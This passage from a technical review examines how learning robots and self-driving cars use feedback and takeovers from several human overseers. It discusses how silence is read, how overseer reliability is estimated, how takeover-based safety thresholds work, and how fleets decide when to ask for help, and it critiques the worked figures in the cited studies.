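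One person's silence can mean different things at different times. In Loftin's first volunteer study, trainers changed strategy between the first and second half of the session in 15% of cases, most often from reward-focused to balanced. One participant described waiting until the dog had improved, then rewarding correct moves only occasionally and still ignoring mistakes. Silence after correct moves would then become common, but SABL would still treat it as evidence of a mistake.

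Several of the same researchers later showed that feedback depends on what the overseer has come to expect (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017, *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*). People watched a virtual dog walk to a goal badly, adequately or well for two rounds. In the third round, every dog took the same adequate route. On a scale from −50 to 50, people gave its first step an average of +9.8 if the dog had been bad before, −18.3 if it had been adequate and −10.8 if it had been good. They rated every step, so the experiment did not measure silence, but it casts doubt on any model in which feedback depends only on whether the action is correct.

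Their own learning method, COACH, treats feedback as a judgement of whether an action was better or worse than the agent's usual behaviour. Silence leaves the policy unchanged, so trainers can stop rewarding a behaviour the agent has already learned without undoing that learning. However, the agent learns nothing from actions that get no feedback.

*Policy Shaping* (Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, 2013) ignored silence and used "right" and "wrong" labels as direct evidence about which action is best. It multiplied the resulting probabilities by those the agent had worked out from its own score in a game. *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers* (Cederborg, Grover and colleagues, 2015) tested this method with 26 people, who judged recorded moves in a small version of Pac-Man and stayed silent about 30% of the time. The agent learned faster when the program counted silence as approval, even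 with people who had been told that Pac-Man would take silence to mean it could have done better.

That seems to conflict with Loftin's results, possibly because most of the recorded moves were good. Cederborg and colleagues found that labelling every move "good" worked better than labelling every move "bad". If 90% of moves are good, a move that a reward-focused overseer meets with silence still has a 59% chance of being good. The best reading of silence therefore depends on the machine's competence as well as on the overseer. Cederborg and colleagues suggested tailoring the reading to each overseer, since silence might mean "acceptable" from some people, "not quite right" from others, and nothing from a third group.

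### Several overseers of different reliability

*Reinforcement Learning with Feedback from Multiple Humans with Diverse Skills* (Yamagata, McConville and Santos-Rodríguez, 2021) extended policy shaping to groups of overseers. Each overseer has a reliability, *C*, the chance that their label is correct. A "right" label multiplies the odds that the action is correct by *C* / (1 − *C*), and a "wrong" label divides the odds by the same number.

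If someone with a reliability of 0.9 says "right" and someone with 0.6 says "wrong", the odds in favour of "right" are 9 divided by 1.5, or 6 to 1. A third person who is right only 20% of the time is also useful. If they say "wrong", the odds rise to 24 to 1.

The program estimates each person's reliability during training, again by expectation maximisation. It compares their labels with its current estimate of the best action, which it bases on both the game score and the labels. In a test with eight simulated overseers, whose reliabilities ranged from 0.2 to 0.9, all the estimates approached the true values. The agent also learned faster than one that assumed a reliability of 0.8 for everyone.

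This works if everyone agrees about the goal and some people are better at judging it. But a cautious overseer may object to risky moves that usually raise the score. If more than half of this person's labels go against the score, their estimated reliability falls below 0.5, and the program starts to treat their objections as recommendations. Yamagata and colleagues note that a low estimate can indicate a badly designed reward as well as a bad overseer, and suggest that whoever runs the system should check both.

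For tasks without a game score, *MTIRL* (Guo, Norman and Gerding, 2022) estimates each overseer's reliability from how often they agree with the group's weighted verdict. It assumes that more than half of the overseers do better than chance. In simulations with 50 overseers, the method beat a simple majority vote in almost every setting, and the advantage was larger when overseers differed more in reliability. The program also asks again about cases where the verdict was close. But because reliability is measured by agreement with the group, a cautious minority would lose influence every time it objected to something the others accepted.

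Both methods for groups keep separate estimates for each person but don't use silence as evidence. Work on single overseers makes more use of it. Korkmaz and Bıyık model the decision not to intervene, using a cost of intervening where Loftin uses silence rates. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) extends the idea to people who can choose between several kinds of feedback. If someone switches a robot off when they could have corrected it, that choice is evidence about what they want.

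To use silence from a whole group, a program would need to estimate each person's silence rates and reliability, and to know who was watching at each moment. Each of Yamagata's simulated overseers commented on only 20% of the agent's actions. Their silence was random, so ignoring it lost no information. With real people whose silence depends on what they think of the action, ignoring it would throw away evidence about every action they watched without commenting.

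## Driving: one driver's takeovers and five faulty racers

When a driver takes over from a car in training, the correction shows how to drive, and its timing shows how much risk the driver would tolerate. HG-DAgger trains the policy on the corrections and uses their timing to compute a safety threshold for the finished car.

### A safety threshold from takeovers

Kelly and colleagues trained several neural networks on the same driving data. The networks in such an ensemble tend to agree in familiar situations and disagree in unfamiliar ones. The researchers call this disagreement "doubt" and calculate the threshold from it:

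1. At each step, every network proposes a steering angle and a speed.
2. The program works out the variance of the angles and the variance of the speeds, then takes the square root of the sum of their squares. If the variances are 0.3 and 0.4, the doubt is 0.5.
3. Each time the driver takes over, the program logs the doubt at that moment.
4. After training, the program sets the threshold to the mean of the last quarter of the log.

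Earlier entries don't count because they come from policies that differ more from the final one. The car's estimated safe region is then the set of states where the doubt is no higher than the threshold.

In the test task, the car had to weave between stationary cars spaced about 30 metres apart on a two-lane road. Each method started from a policy cloned from 10,000 human actions and added about 2,000 more in each of five rounds. In simulation, HG-DAgger learned faster and more steadily than DAgger and behaviour cloning. DAgger became unstable in later rounds, and Kelly and colleagues suspect that the driver's labels got worse as the driver's inputs controlled the car less often.

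To test the threshold, they started the trained policy close to obstacles, in states with doubt either below or above it:

| Doubt at the start | Collisions per km | Road departures per km | Average time off the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below the threshold | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.6 s |
| Above the threshold | 7.5 | 12.1 | 3.7 s |

Kelly and colleagues also trained policies on a real car. The driver could see simulated obstacles and used a second steering wheel and set of pedals, while a safety driver kept watch. In the test drives, the policy from behaviour cloning had one collision and left the road six times, DAgger's had one collision and left the road once, and HG-DAgger's had no collisions and stayed on the road. HG-DAgger's steering was also the most similar to a human's. But the published rates imply that the test drives were only about a kilometre long, and a policy that averages one collision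 per kilometre would have a 37% chance of finishing a kilometre without one. Kelly and colleagues treat the result only as a reason for further tests.

### Whose caution the threshold copies

Kelly and colleagues describe a single expert, so the threshold reflected only one person's caution. Suppose instead that Anna takes over at a doubt of 0.2 and Ben at 0.6, and that Anna logs twice as many takeovers. The mean is then (2 × 0.2 + 0.6) / 3, or 0.33, rather than the midpoint of 0.4, because Anna's more frequent takeovers give her threshold twice the weight. A threshold of 0.33 suits neither of them, since Anna would take over at a doubt of 0.25, which is below it, and Ben would not take over at 0.5, which is above it.

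Using only the last quarter of the log makes the threshold depend on the rota as well. If the last 75 of 300 entries all come from a final shift by Ben, the threshold is 0.6 and Anna's 200 takeovers have no effect on it, whereas a final shift by Anna would make it 0.2. Even if they alternate, Anna's takeovers are probably over-represented in the late entries. As the policy improves, its doubt should reach 0.6 less often, so Ben's takeovers would become rare before Anna's.

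Kelly and colleagues used the real car's policy to map the road, marking each point as safe or dangerous according to the policy's doubt there. With the threshold from the driver's takeovers, the maps matched the actual free road and obstacles well across 40 random layouts. A threshold three times as high marked dangerous areas as safe, and one a third as high marked safe areas as dangerous. Ben's threshold is three times Anna's, so if hers gave a good map, his would give a dangerous one, and if his gave a good map, hers would be far too cautious.

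The mean is also a strange choice for the boundary of a safe region, even with one driver. If the doubt levels at a driver's takeovers are spread evenly around their mean, half of the takeovers happen below the threshold, in states the program then classifies as safe. A lower percentile of the log would match the driver's judgement more often, but somebody would have to choose the percentile.

A perceptive driver can also look cautious when measured by doubt. The networks may all agree on a wrong action, for example because none of them has learned about a certain kind of obstacle. A driver who notices the mistake and takes over adds a low doubt value to the log, while a driver who misses it adds nothing. The threshold falls because the first driver is better at noticing mistakes, and the car becomes more hesitant everywhere.

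Keeping a separate log for each driver would at least stop the number of takeovers from deciding the outcome. The program would report 0.2 for Anna and 0.6 for Ben, and whoever runs the system would have to choose between the two values.

### Five racers with faulty steering

In *MEGA-DAgger*, Sun, Yang and colleagues (2023) adapted HG-DAgger to several imperfect overseers, whom they call experts. They tested the method on simulated races in which a small car tries to overtake an opponent. The overseers take turns watching and correcting the learner. Before the corrections enter the training data, a program removes dangerous ones and resolves conflicts between the rest.

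To find dangerous corrections, the program uses a barrier function, *h*, which should be positive when the car is far enough from the nearest obstacle and negative when it is too close. The printed formula is:

**h = (x of car − x of obstacle)² − (y of car − y of obstacle)² − α²**

Here *x* and *y* are map coordinates, and α is the minimum safe distance, which was 0.42 in the experiments. The minus sign between the two squared differences looks like a mistake. If the obstacle is one unit away in the *x* direction, *h* is 1 − 0 − 0.18 = 0.82, so the car counts as safe. If it is one unit away in the *y* direction, *h* is 0 − 1 − 0.18 = −1.18, so the car counts as unsafe, and moving further away in that direction would make *h* even lower. With a plus sign, the two terms would add up to the squared distance, and *h* would be 0.82 in both cases.

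The filter then checks how fast this margin shrinks:

**safety score = h at the next step − (1 − γ) × h now**

The designer chooses γ, which is above 0 and at most 1. As long as the car is outside the minimum distance, the score stays positive if *h* falls by less than the fraction γ of its current value in one step. Suppose γ is 0.5 and the car is 2 units from an obstacle, which makes *h* (with the plus sign) 3.82. The score is 1.15 if the next step brings the car to 1.8 units, and −0.65 if it brings the car to 1.2 units. Once the score is negative, the program ends the run and deletes the 70 steps before that point, because the driving had probably gone wrong earlier.

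The remaining corrections may still contradict each other, so the program resolves conflicts in three steps:

1. It compares the new observations with the stored ones. Each observation is a laser scan of the surroundings, reduced to 108 distances.
2. It treats scans with a cosine similarity above 0.95 as the same situation.
3. It scales the safety score and the car's speed to between 0 and 1 and adds them. The action with the highest total replaces all the other actions in the group.

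Cosine similarity compares the pattern of distances but not their size. If every distance in one scan is twice as long as in another, the two scans still have a similarity of 1. The program could therefore choose the same action for two cars even though one has twice as much room. That may do little harm on a race track of fairly constant width, but a car on ordinary roads would need a different measure.

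All five experts used the same controller, which had won a race for small autonomous cars in 2022. Sun and colleagues made them imperfect by reversing the steering at random, with a probability of 50%. Only the random numbers differed from one expert to the next. These are the average results over five trials:

| Driver | Collisions | Overtakes |
|---|---|---|
| MEGA-DAgger's policy | 21.2% | 78.1% |
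| Best expert | 29.1% | 70.6% |
| Average of the five experts | 34.8% | 64.9% |
| Worst expert | 40.1% | 59.4% |

The policy did better than every expert it learned from. Sun and colleagues attribute this to the experts tending to crash in different parts of the track, so one could drive well where another failed. This works best when errors are random. If five experts each have an independent 50% chance of steering the wrong way in the same situation, at least one steers correctly 97% of the time (1 − 0.5^5). The program then only has to recognise the right action. People who all react too late would not correct each other.

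The filter seems to have contributed more than the conflict rule. MEGA-DAgger improved on plain HG-DAgger by about 45% on average, but by only about 15% on HG-DAgger with the filter added. Both versions of HG-DAgger learned from one expert, while MEGA-DAgger learned from five, so that 15% could come from the variety of experts as well as from the conflict rule. Training on all five experts' filtered data without the conflict rule would have separated the two effects.

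Performance also peaked at about 300 of the 1,000 training runs and then declined. Sun and colleagues suspect that bad demonstrations slipped past the filter and built up in the data. If so, more supervision by the same people can make the policy worse, and someone has to test it regularly to know when to stop.

### Errors are not differences in caution

All five experts used the same controller, so they applied the same standard for a safe gap and differed only in their mistakes. Sun and colleagues cite aggressive and conservative drivers as a motivation for their work, but the experiment included neither. Testing differences in style would require experts that steer without faults and keep different distances from the opponent.

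With such experts, the designer's score would settle the disagreement. Suppose Anna's action gets 0.9 for safety and 0.3 for speed, and Ben's gets 0.5 and 0.9. Ben's total is higher, 1.4 to 1.2, so his action replaces Anna's in the training data. If safety counts double, Anna's total is higher, 2.1 to 1.9. Sun and colleagues note that designers can set these weights as they prefer.

The scaling can also affect which action wins. Suppose the program scales the scores within each group of similar situations, and one group contains only Anna's safer action and Ben's faster one. Anna's action then gets 1 for safety and 0 for speed, and Ben's gets 0 and 1, so they always tie. Now Carla adds an action that is as unsafe as Ben's and much slower than either. Anna's speed might then score 0.5 instead of 0, so her action would beat Ben's by 1.5 to 1 only because a poor action joined the group.

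The filter would also treat the two drivers unequally. Ben takes over late, when the car is close to an obstacle and still approaching it. Even if he brakes well, the margin may keep shrinking quickly at first. The filter would then delete his correction and keep Anna's earlier, calmer ones, so the policy would lose the recovery examples it most needs from Ben. The designer's choices of α and γ determine how often this happens.

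### How drivers take over on real roads

Real takeovers are messier than those in simulated races. For *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, Wang and Zhou (2026) collected 16,446 takeovers from 364 drivers and 99 car models. The cars controlled their own speed and steering while the drivers supervised. Each recording covers the ten seconds before and after the system switched off.

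In about 60% of the clips, the driver was turning, changing lanes, or stopping at something like a red light or stop sign, so most of these takeovers were probably not objections. A training method that treats every takeover as a sign of failure, as RLIF does, would penalise good driving before every turn. The clips are also hard to sort. When members of the research team relabelled 325 of them without seeing the first labels, they chose the same category 79.4% of the time.

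Wang and Zhou kept 6,206 takeovers in which the car was staying in its lane or following another vehicle. When drivers braked or steered, they began before the system switched off in 65.6% of cases, typically by less than a tenth of a second. The situation often got worse afterwards, as measured by time to collision, which is the gap to the vehicle ahead divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. In 78.5% of the 2,031 cases in which the car was still closing in, the minimum time to collision was lower in the next five seconds than in the previous five. When drivers braked, average time to collision reached its minimum about 1.2 seconds after the system switched off.

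A correction can be good even if it includes a dangerous moment, because braking takes time to work. MEGA-DAgger's filter could easily reject such emergency braking.

Wang and Zhou also looked for what prompts a takeover. They fitted a formula to how people braked after taking over, then used it to estimate how a human would have driven during the second before each moment of automated driving. They compared this estimate with what the car did, using looming, the inverse of time to collision, as the measure. A car that closes a 25-metre gap at 5 metres per second has a looming of 0.2 per second. For every 0.01 by which the car's looming exceeded the estimate, the odds of a takeover in the next quarter of a second were about 20% higher.

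This resembles the rule in RLIF, where overseers step in if the machine's action is sufficiently worse than their own. The association also appeared in comparisons of moments from the same drive, so it doesn't arise only because some drivers both follow closely and take over often. But the measure improves predictions only a little. The model scored a moment just before a takeover higher than another moment 75.6% of the time without the measure and 76.5% of the time with it.

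The formula describes an average driver. Wang and Zhou did not estimate personal thresholds, but the recordings might allow it for some drivers. They include an average of 45 takeovers per driver, or 17 after the sorting, though some drivers contributed far more than others. The researchers also sampled parts of the same drives where nobody intervened, which a personal model would need too.

### Slow reactions and high thresholds

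Experiments on takeover times often measure instead how quickly drivers respond when the car asks them to take over. These times vary widely. Wang and Zhou cite a 2017 study by Eriksson and Stanton in which responses to non-urgent requests took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025), a systematic review, cites an analysis of 1,143 takeovers in which the mean time ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds across four manufacturers. Takeover times also vary with age, and they tend to be shorter in urgent situations and longer when the driver is doing a demanding task.

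These figures measure how quickly people respond after the car requests a takeover, not how bad things must look before they intervene on their own. But slow reactions can also make a driver who intervenes unprompted look more permissive. HG-DAgger, for example, would probably log higher doubt values for that driver.

Time pressure can also change what one person chooses. In *Actual Achieved Gain and Optimal Perceived Gain*, Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2025) asked 315 people to rate the gains and losses from decisions such as overtaking or avoiding a collision. In two simulator studies with 54 participants each, they then compared drivers' choices with the ones that would have maximised those gains. With more than 3.5 seconds to decide, drivers came close to the best choice. With less time, they tended towards simple, cautious decisions, such as always avoiding a collision whatever the car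 suggested.

If this holds for drivers who supervise a learning car, emergencies reveal little about how they differ, because Anna and Ben would both brake. We would learn more about their thresholds from situations that leave several seconds to decide, but a dataset of only critical events would omit them.

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving*, model the first seconds after a takeover with separate parameters for three human limits: errors in judging distance, reaction delay, and aversion to objects that approach fast. The last of these enters the driver's imagined reward as a penalty:

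**penalty = c × tanh(1 / time to arrival)**

The tanh term rises from 0 towards 1 as the time to arrival gets shorter, reaching 0.20 at five seconds and 0.46 at two. A driver with a *c* of 3 therefore feels a larger penalty at five seconds (0.59) than a driver with a *c* of 1 feels at two (0.46), and will want to brake much sooner even if both see and react equally well.

The program estimates these parameters for each driver during the takeover. It starts with many guesses, checks how well each one predicts the driver's next movements, and gives more weight to the better ones. In a study with 41 drivers, the program anticipated more of the dangerous takeovers, and anticipated them earlier, than a version with fixed parameters. The estimates also changed along with measurements of the drivers' eye movements.

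Sun, Wang and colleagues wanted to help a driver who has just taken over, and did not train a driving policy. But a program would need the same separation to determine whether Ben brakes late because he is slow to move his foot or because he tolerates more risk. However, the changes within a single takeover suggest that a threshold estimated from someone's calm moments may not apply a few seconds later.

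### Skilled and unskilled drivers teaching a car

Wu, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Human-in-the-Loop Deep Reinforcement Learning with Application to Autonomous Driving*, had 40 people take over from a simulated car whenever they thought it necessary. The participants differed in proficiency, and some had no driving licence. The car learned both from their actions and from a reward the researchers had written.

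To limit the harm from poor guidance, the program gives each human action this weight:

**weight = λ^k × (e^(Q of human action − Q of policy's action) − 1), or 0 if the human action is worse**

Q is the program's estimate of the action value, *k* is the number of the training episode, and λ is slightly below 1. At the start of training, a human action with a Q 1 higher than the policy's gets a weight of about 1.7, and one with a Q 0.1 higher gets about 0.1. If λ is 0.99, all weights fall to 37% of these values after 100 episodes. Wu and colleagues conclude that the method improves training without requiring particular expertise from the people who guide it.

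Both the weight and the policy's caution depend on the reward. If the reward makes proceeding through Anna's disputed band more valuable than braking, the program gives her braking there a weight of zero once it has learned this. It treats excessive caution the same way as clumsy steering. Early in training, when its estimates of Q are still poor, the program may give the wrong people's actions a high weight, and λ also reduces the weights least during this period.

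*Trustworthy Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) combined human takeovers with a conventional formula-based driving model, and compared a professional and an amateur as mentors. The car committed 16.61 safety violations in training under the professional and 35.19 under the amateur. Luck may explain part of the gap, because the researchers ran this kind of sensitivity test only once and their three main runs had a standard deviation of about 10 violations. The comparison is also about skill, and it doesn't show whether the two mentors stepped in at different times.

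The main results from the same simulator suggest that the training method can matter more than the mentor. After 30,000 steps, 26% of them driven by a person, the combined method completed 85% of its test drives. HG-DAgger completed 20% and IWR 61%, although people drove for over 70% of their 50,000 steps. But the researchers ran HG-DAgger and IWR only once each, and every experiment with a human mentor allowed the mentor at most five errors, a more favorable condition than real drivers would provide.

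A real car has also learned from takeovers. In *From Learning to Mastery* (2025), the human driver intervened often during the first 10,000 steps and less often between 10,000 and 40,000. By 80,000 steps, the car could complete its route without help. The policy clearly improved, since it could hardly have finished the route at the start. But the takeover rate also depends on how permissive the driver was.

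### A program that takes over

Driving researchers often replace the human overseer with a program. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *TakeAD*, give a lack of public takeover data as the reason that academic research had hardly explored how to learn from takeovers. They used a rule-based driver that receives the exact positions of everything in the simulator. It runs alongside the learning policy and takes over for two seconds if either of two things happens:

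- It predicts a collision.
- Its steering command differs from the policy's by more than 0.2.

The policy first learns to imitate the program's actions. It then goes through preference training, a technique from language models that makes a better answer more probable relative to a worse one. Here the better answer is the program's action, and the worse one is the policy's own most likely action. This process was repeated over several rounds, each with about 6,000 to 8,600 new samples.

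On 220 difficult test routes, the driving score, which combines progress with rule-keeping, rose from 61.82 to 71.39. The share of routes that the car completed on time and without violations rose from 25.35% to 40.83%. After one round, imitation alone raised the score to 63.64, preference training alone to 63.44, and the two together to 65.85. The policy stopped improving after the fourth round, which Liu and colleagues attributed to the limits of the underlying model, such as its inability to recognise the state of traffic lights.

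As with a robot gate, the designers decide how cautious this overseer is, and halving the steering limit to 0.1 would make it stricter. The steering rule triggers a takeover whenever the policy's steering differs too much from the program's, even if the policy's way round an obstacle is just as safe. A human overseer might well accept both.

If Anna and Ben supplied the takeovers instead, the comparisons in the disputed band would again all come from Anna, because Ben doesn't take over there and so produces none. Wang and Zhou have since made their recordings available on request, so researchers could now test this kind of training on real drivers, though they would first have to separate out the turns and traffic lights.

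### Conservative and aggressive labellers

People also disagree about safety when they judge recorded driving and cannot take over. Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your Trajectory Displacement Safe in Long-tail?*, showed five people 151 difficult traffic scenes with two paths drawn into each, one driven by a human expert and one planned by an AI system. The five people judged whether the planned path added any danger, and could answer "not sure".

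The three labellers who belonged to the research team agreed in 79.31% of cases. Their Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.71. The other two labellers were less consistent. The researchers attribute some of the disagreement to drivers' preferences, which they say range from conservative to aggressive, but they did not measure these preferences. They also found other causes. Some labellers mistook a two-way road for a one-way road, and some missed a small deviation. Others thought the deviation too small to matter, which is the only one of these three causes that clearly involves a difference in threshold.

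The labellers agreed more after training. Two of the three team members were at first about as inconsistent as the outsiders, but improved after the researchers added more examples to the instructions, which told labellers to count plausible future risks as dangers. Their agreement came partly from being taught the same strict threshold, so we can't infer from it how much caution drivers in general would want.

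The researchers then trained models to predict the labels. For one data set, they counted a scene as dangerous if at least one team member had labelled it so. This gives the most cautious labeller the final say, as happens when several people each have a brake pedal. Both fine-tuned models were right in 72% of test scenes. After the researchers removed the scenes on which labellers disagreed, the smaller model's accuracy rose to 92.9% and the larger model's to 100%. The test set must have been tiny, since 13 correct answers out of 14 would give 92.9%. Removing disputed scenes makes the labels more reliable, but it also removes every case in which a cautious and a permissive person would want the car to behave differently.

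## A robot fleet with several supervisors

Firms with large robot fleets, such as Amazon and Waymo, use a robot gate, which means the robots call remote staff when they get stuck or run into danger. *Fleet-DAgger* (Hoque, Chen and colleagues, 2022) turned this arrangement into a learning problem. All the robots run the same policy, a few overseers (supervisors, in the paper) help one robot each, and a program decides who helps which robot. The policy trains on everything the overseers do while steering.

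At each step, the program goes through the fleet:

1. It gives every robot a priority score.
2. Overseers who have just started helping a robot stay with it for a minimum time.
3. Free overseers go to the robots with the highest scores.
4. Robots with a score of zero get no help, even if somebody is free.

The paper's own scoring rule puts robots that have failed and need a physical reset first, then robots with high doubt (disagreement between networks, as in HG-DAgger), then robots that will probably fail soon. Doubt and risk of failure count only above thresholds that the researchers chose. The risk threshold was 0.5 for all three simulated tasks, and the doubt threshold was 0.05 for two of them and 0.15 for the third.

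### Return on human effort

Hoque and colleagues judge such a system by how much the fleet achieves for the help it gets:

**return on human effort = (people ÷ robots) × total reward ÷ (1 + human time)**

In the experiments, the reward is 1 for each completed task, and human time is measured in hundreds of steps. If 100 robots complete 600 tasks while ten people help for 2,900 steps in total, the return is 0.1 × 600 ÷ (1 + 29), or 2. If a higher alarm level cuts the help to 1,400 steps and the completed tasks to 450, the return rises to 3, although the fleet does a quarter less work. A permissive gate can therefore score higher, unless failures reduce the reward enough to outweigh the time saved.

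With 100 simulated robots and ten programmed overseers, the new rule achieved a return up to 8.8 times higher than simpler rules. Choosing carefully which robots to help did less for the policy itself. Running without further corrections, the policy trained under the new rule completed 771 walking tasks, compared with 746 for a policy trained with about as much help given to randomly chosen robots. For turning a cube in a robot hand, random choice produced the better policy, which completed 7,360 tasks compared with 6,033 under the new rule.

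Hoque and colleagues assume that all overseers would do the same thing in the same state, so it makes no difference who answers a call. They list this as a limitation. In a test with four real robot arms and two people, the new rule's advantage was small. They suspect that doubt is a poor measure of the need for help when the overseers are real people, who may choose arbitrarily between equally good actions. This can make the networks disagree even when the robot doesn't need help.

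### When the average of two good actions fails

In *IIFL*, Datta, Hoque and colleagues (2023) dropped the assumption that overseers are identical. Each person can do the task in their own way, as long as that way is nearly optimal.

Differences of this kind can ruin an ordinary cloned policy. For example, a robot may reach a fork with an obstacle straight ahead, where half of the recorded actions go up (+1), half go down (−1), and both routes lead to the goal. Training usually minimises the squared error. A policy that always predicts +1 has an error of 0 on half of the examples and 4 on the other half, for an average of 2. A policy that always predicts 0 has an error of 1 on every example. Training therefore favours 0, an action nobody took, and a robot that is also moving forward drives into the obstacle.

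Datta and colleagues built a maze with such a fork and cloned a policy from 100 demonstrations, all generated by a program that picked a route at random. The policy never got past the fork, because the two directions cancelled out. In the data, one overseer who alternates between routes looks the same as two overseers with different habits.

Their remedy is an energy-based policy. An ordinary policy network takes in a state and outputs an action. An energy-based one takes in a state and an action and outputs a number, the energy E(s,a), which is low if the action resembles what people did there. The energies define a probability for each action:

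**π(a|s) = e^(−E(s,a)) ÷ Z(s)**

Z(s) is the sum of e^(−E) over all possible actions, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. If "up" and "down" both have an energy of 0 and "straight ahead" has an energy of 4, their probabilities are 49.5%, 49.5% and 0.9%. During training, the program generates alternatives to each human action and lowers the human action's energy relative to theirs.

Energy-based cloning got the robot past the fork but failed further on. The test added a wind to the corridor that was absent from the demonstrations, and the robot had not learned how to get back to the middle. In 100 trials, the success rate was 0% for both ordinary and energy-based cloning and 100% for IIFL, which adds corrections during training. The maze test did not include ordinary cloning with corrections, which would probably still have struggled at the fork.

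### Measuring doubt in an energy-based policy

A robot needs a measure of uncertainty to decide when to call for help, and disagreement between predicted actions no longer works. At the fork, one network may pick "up" and another "down" even when both assign high probability to both actions. Datta and colleagues instead train two energy-based policies on different samples of the data and compare their full distributions of actions.

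They use the Jeffreys divergence, which adds up two terms. The first is the average of log π₁ − log π₂ over actions drawn from π₁. The second is the average of log π₂ − log π₁ over actions drawn from π₂. The obstacle is Z, which is very hard to compute when the actions are continuous. But log π equals −E − log Z, so the first term contains log Z₂ − log Z₁ and the second contains log Z₁ − log Z₂. These cancel, leaving only energies:

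**divergence = average over π₁ of (E₂ − E₁) + average over π₂ of (E₁ − E₂)**

If both policies give "up" and "down" an energy of 0 at the fork, the divergence is 0, whichever way each would go. In an unfamiliar place, the first policy might give "up" 0 and "down" 4, while the second gives "up" 4 and "down" 0. The divergence is then about 7.7, and the robot should call a supervisor. Adding 100 to all the first policy's energies would lower the first average by 100 and raise the second by 100, so the divergence would stay the same.

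The program estimates the two averages from sampled actions. For 100 simulated robots, this took about 1 second per step. Estimating Z directly took 7 seconds, and the usual comparison of predicted actions took 0.003 seconds.

### Four ways to grasp a cube

Datta and colleagues tested the method on overseers who differ by simulating 100 robot arms stacking cubes. Ten programmed overseers fell into four groups, each with a different way of grasping the cube. In a second test, two people supervised four real arms that pushed a block around an obstacle. When both routes were equally long, one person went clockwise and the other anticlockwise.

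| Method | Cubes: tasks completed | Cubes: return on effort | Blocks: tasks completed | Blocks: return on effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cloning | 0.3 | – | 2.0 | – |
| Energy-based cloning | 0.0 | – | 20.3 | – |
| Ordinary policy, calls for help | 7.0 | 2.30 | 7.0 | 0.13 |
| IIFL | 26.7 | 7.84 | 36.3 | 0.71 |

The paper's abstract reports a "2.8× higher" success rate for IIFL in simulation. IIFL completed 26.7 stacking tasks, 3.8 times as many as the 7.0 completed by the ordinary policy with calls for help. The 2.8 is the increase divided by the starting figure, or (26.7 − 7.0) ÷ 7.0. The "4.5× higher" return on human effort in the block test is calculated the same way from 0.71 against 0.13, which is about 5.5 times as high.

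The stacking result is weaker evidence about learning than it seems, because the policies were frozen during that test and the completed tasks reflect the initial demonstrations and the help the robots received. When help went to randomly chosen robots, IIFL never stacked a cube. In the block test, the policy did learn from the corrections, but energy-based cloning without corrections already beat the ordinary policy with them, so much of the gain came from the type of policy. The two overseers were the researchers themselves, following an agreed rule about which way to go. Neither test included an overseer who was more cautious than the others or worse at the task.

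### Teachers who never agree

Overseers who disagree can also keep a robot asking for help forever. *Fleet-DAgger* touches on this problem, and *Active Imitation Learning from Multiple Non-Deterministic Teachers* (2020) had already analysed it. The paper divides the variation in overseers' actions into two parts:

**total variance = average variance within one person + variance between people's averages**

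In the junction example, Anna and Ben each have a variance of 36 (6²), and the gap between their averages adds 100 if each supplies half of the data. A policy that learns both habits perfectly will therefore have a variance of 136. If the robot asks for help whenever the variance is above 50, it will still ask at the junction after a million recordings. Raising the limit to 150 would stop these requests, but it might also stop requests in situations the robot hasn't learned to handle.

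In APIL, the paper's own method, a second network learns to predict whether the robot, left alone, will reach the goal or at least halve its remaining distance. The robot asks for help only when the network predicts that it will do neither. On a small grid where every route led to the goal, APIL was the only method that learned never to ask, whichever programmed teachers it had. Methods based on uncertainty kept asking when the teachers varied or disagreed.

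The difference was smaller in a harder task, following written directions through photographs of real buildings. When two teachers with opposite preferences replaced one predictable teacher, APIL went from asking questions at 27.8% of steps to 29.6%, while a method based on total uncertainty went from 27.1% to 34.5%. With the disagreeing teachers, APIL reached the goal 35.7% of the time, about as often as DAgger (34.5%), which asked at every step.

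APIL needs somebody to tell the robot how far it is from the goal. It also doesn't account for risks that don't slow the robot down. Anna and Ben both get through the junction, so a car that only predicts progress would not query either of them about how early to brake.

### Who decides when the robots ask

Letting robots call for help changes whose behaviour enters the training data. When Anna and Ben decide for themselves when to take over, Ben contributes no corrections in the disputed band between risks of 0.2 and 0.6, so a policy that clones corrections learns Anna's caution. If the system instead calls for help at a risk of 0.4 and Ben answers, he takes the controls and proceeds, and the program records this as a correction. If each of them answers half of the calls, the band contains as many "proceed" labels as "brake" labels.

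The system has removed differences in when supervisors step in, but they still act differently once they have control. If some brake where others proceed, an ordinary policy would learn to brake at half strength. An energy-based policy would learn that both actions are acceptable, and might brake one time and proceed the next. Its measured uncertainty would then be low, so it would also stop requesting help. That is harmless when the supervisors are choosing between two equally good routes around an obstacle, but when they disagree about risk, it hides the need for somebody to decide how much risk to accept.

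Whoever configures the system now sets the threshold. For three other simulated tasks, Datta and colleagues ran a cloned policy for 100,000 robot steps and set the alarm at the 99th percentile of its uncertainty. Choosing the 99.5th percentile would have halved the number of alarms on those steps. The threshold also limits whose judgments the policy can learn from. If the car calls a supervisor only when the risk is above 0.7, Anna can't brake at 0.3, so the policy never learns from her caution at that level.

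### Setting the alarm by how much help is available

Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ThriftyDAgger*, ask the person in charge for a number that is easier to choose: the share of steps at which the robot should request help. The program works out the thresholds from this share:

1. It measures the novelty of each state by how much several policy networks disagree there.
2. It estimates risk as 1 minus the (discounted) chance that the policy will complete the task from that state.
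3. If the target is 1%, it sets each threshold so that 1% of the states visited so far lie above it.
4. The robot calls for help when either measure is above its threshold.

Novelty and risk can each trigger a call, so the total can exceed the target. In a simulated task of threading a ring over a peg, novelty triggered calls at 1.15% of steps and risk at 0.79%.

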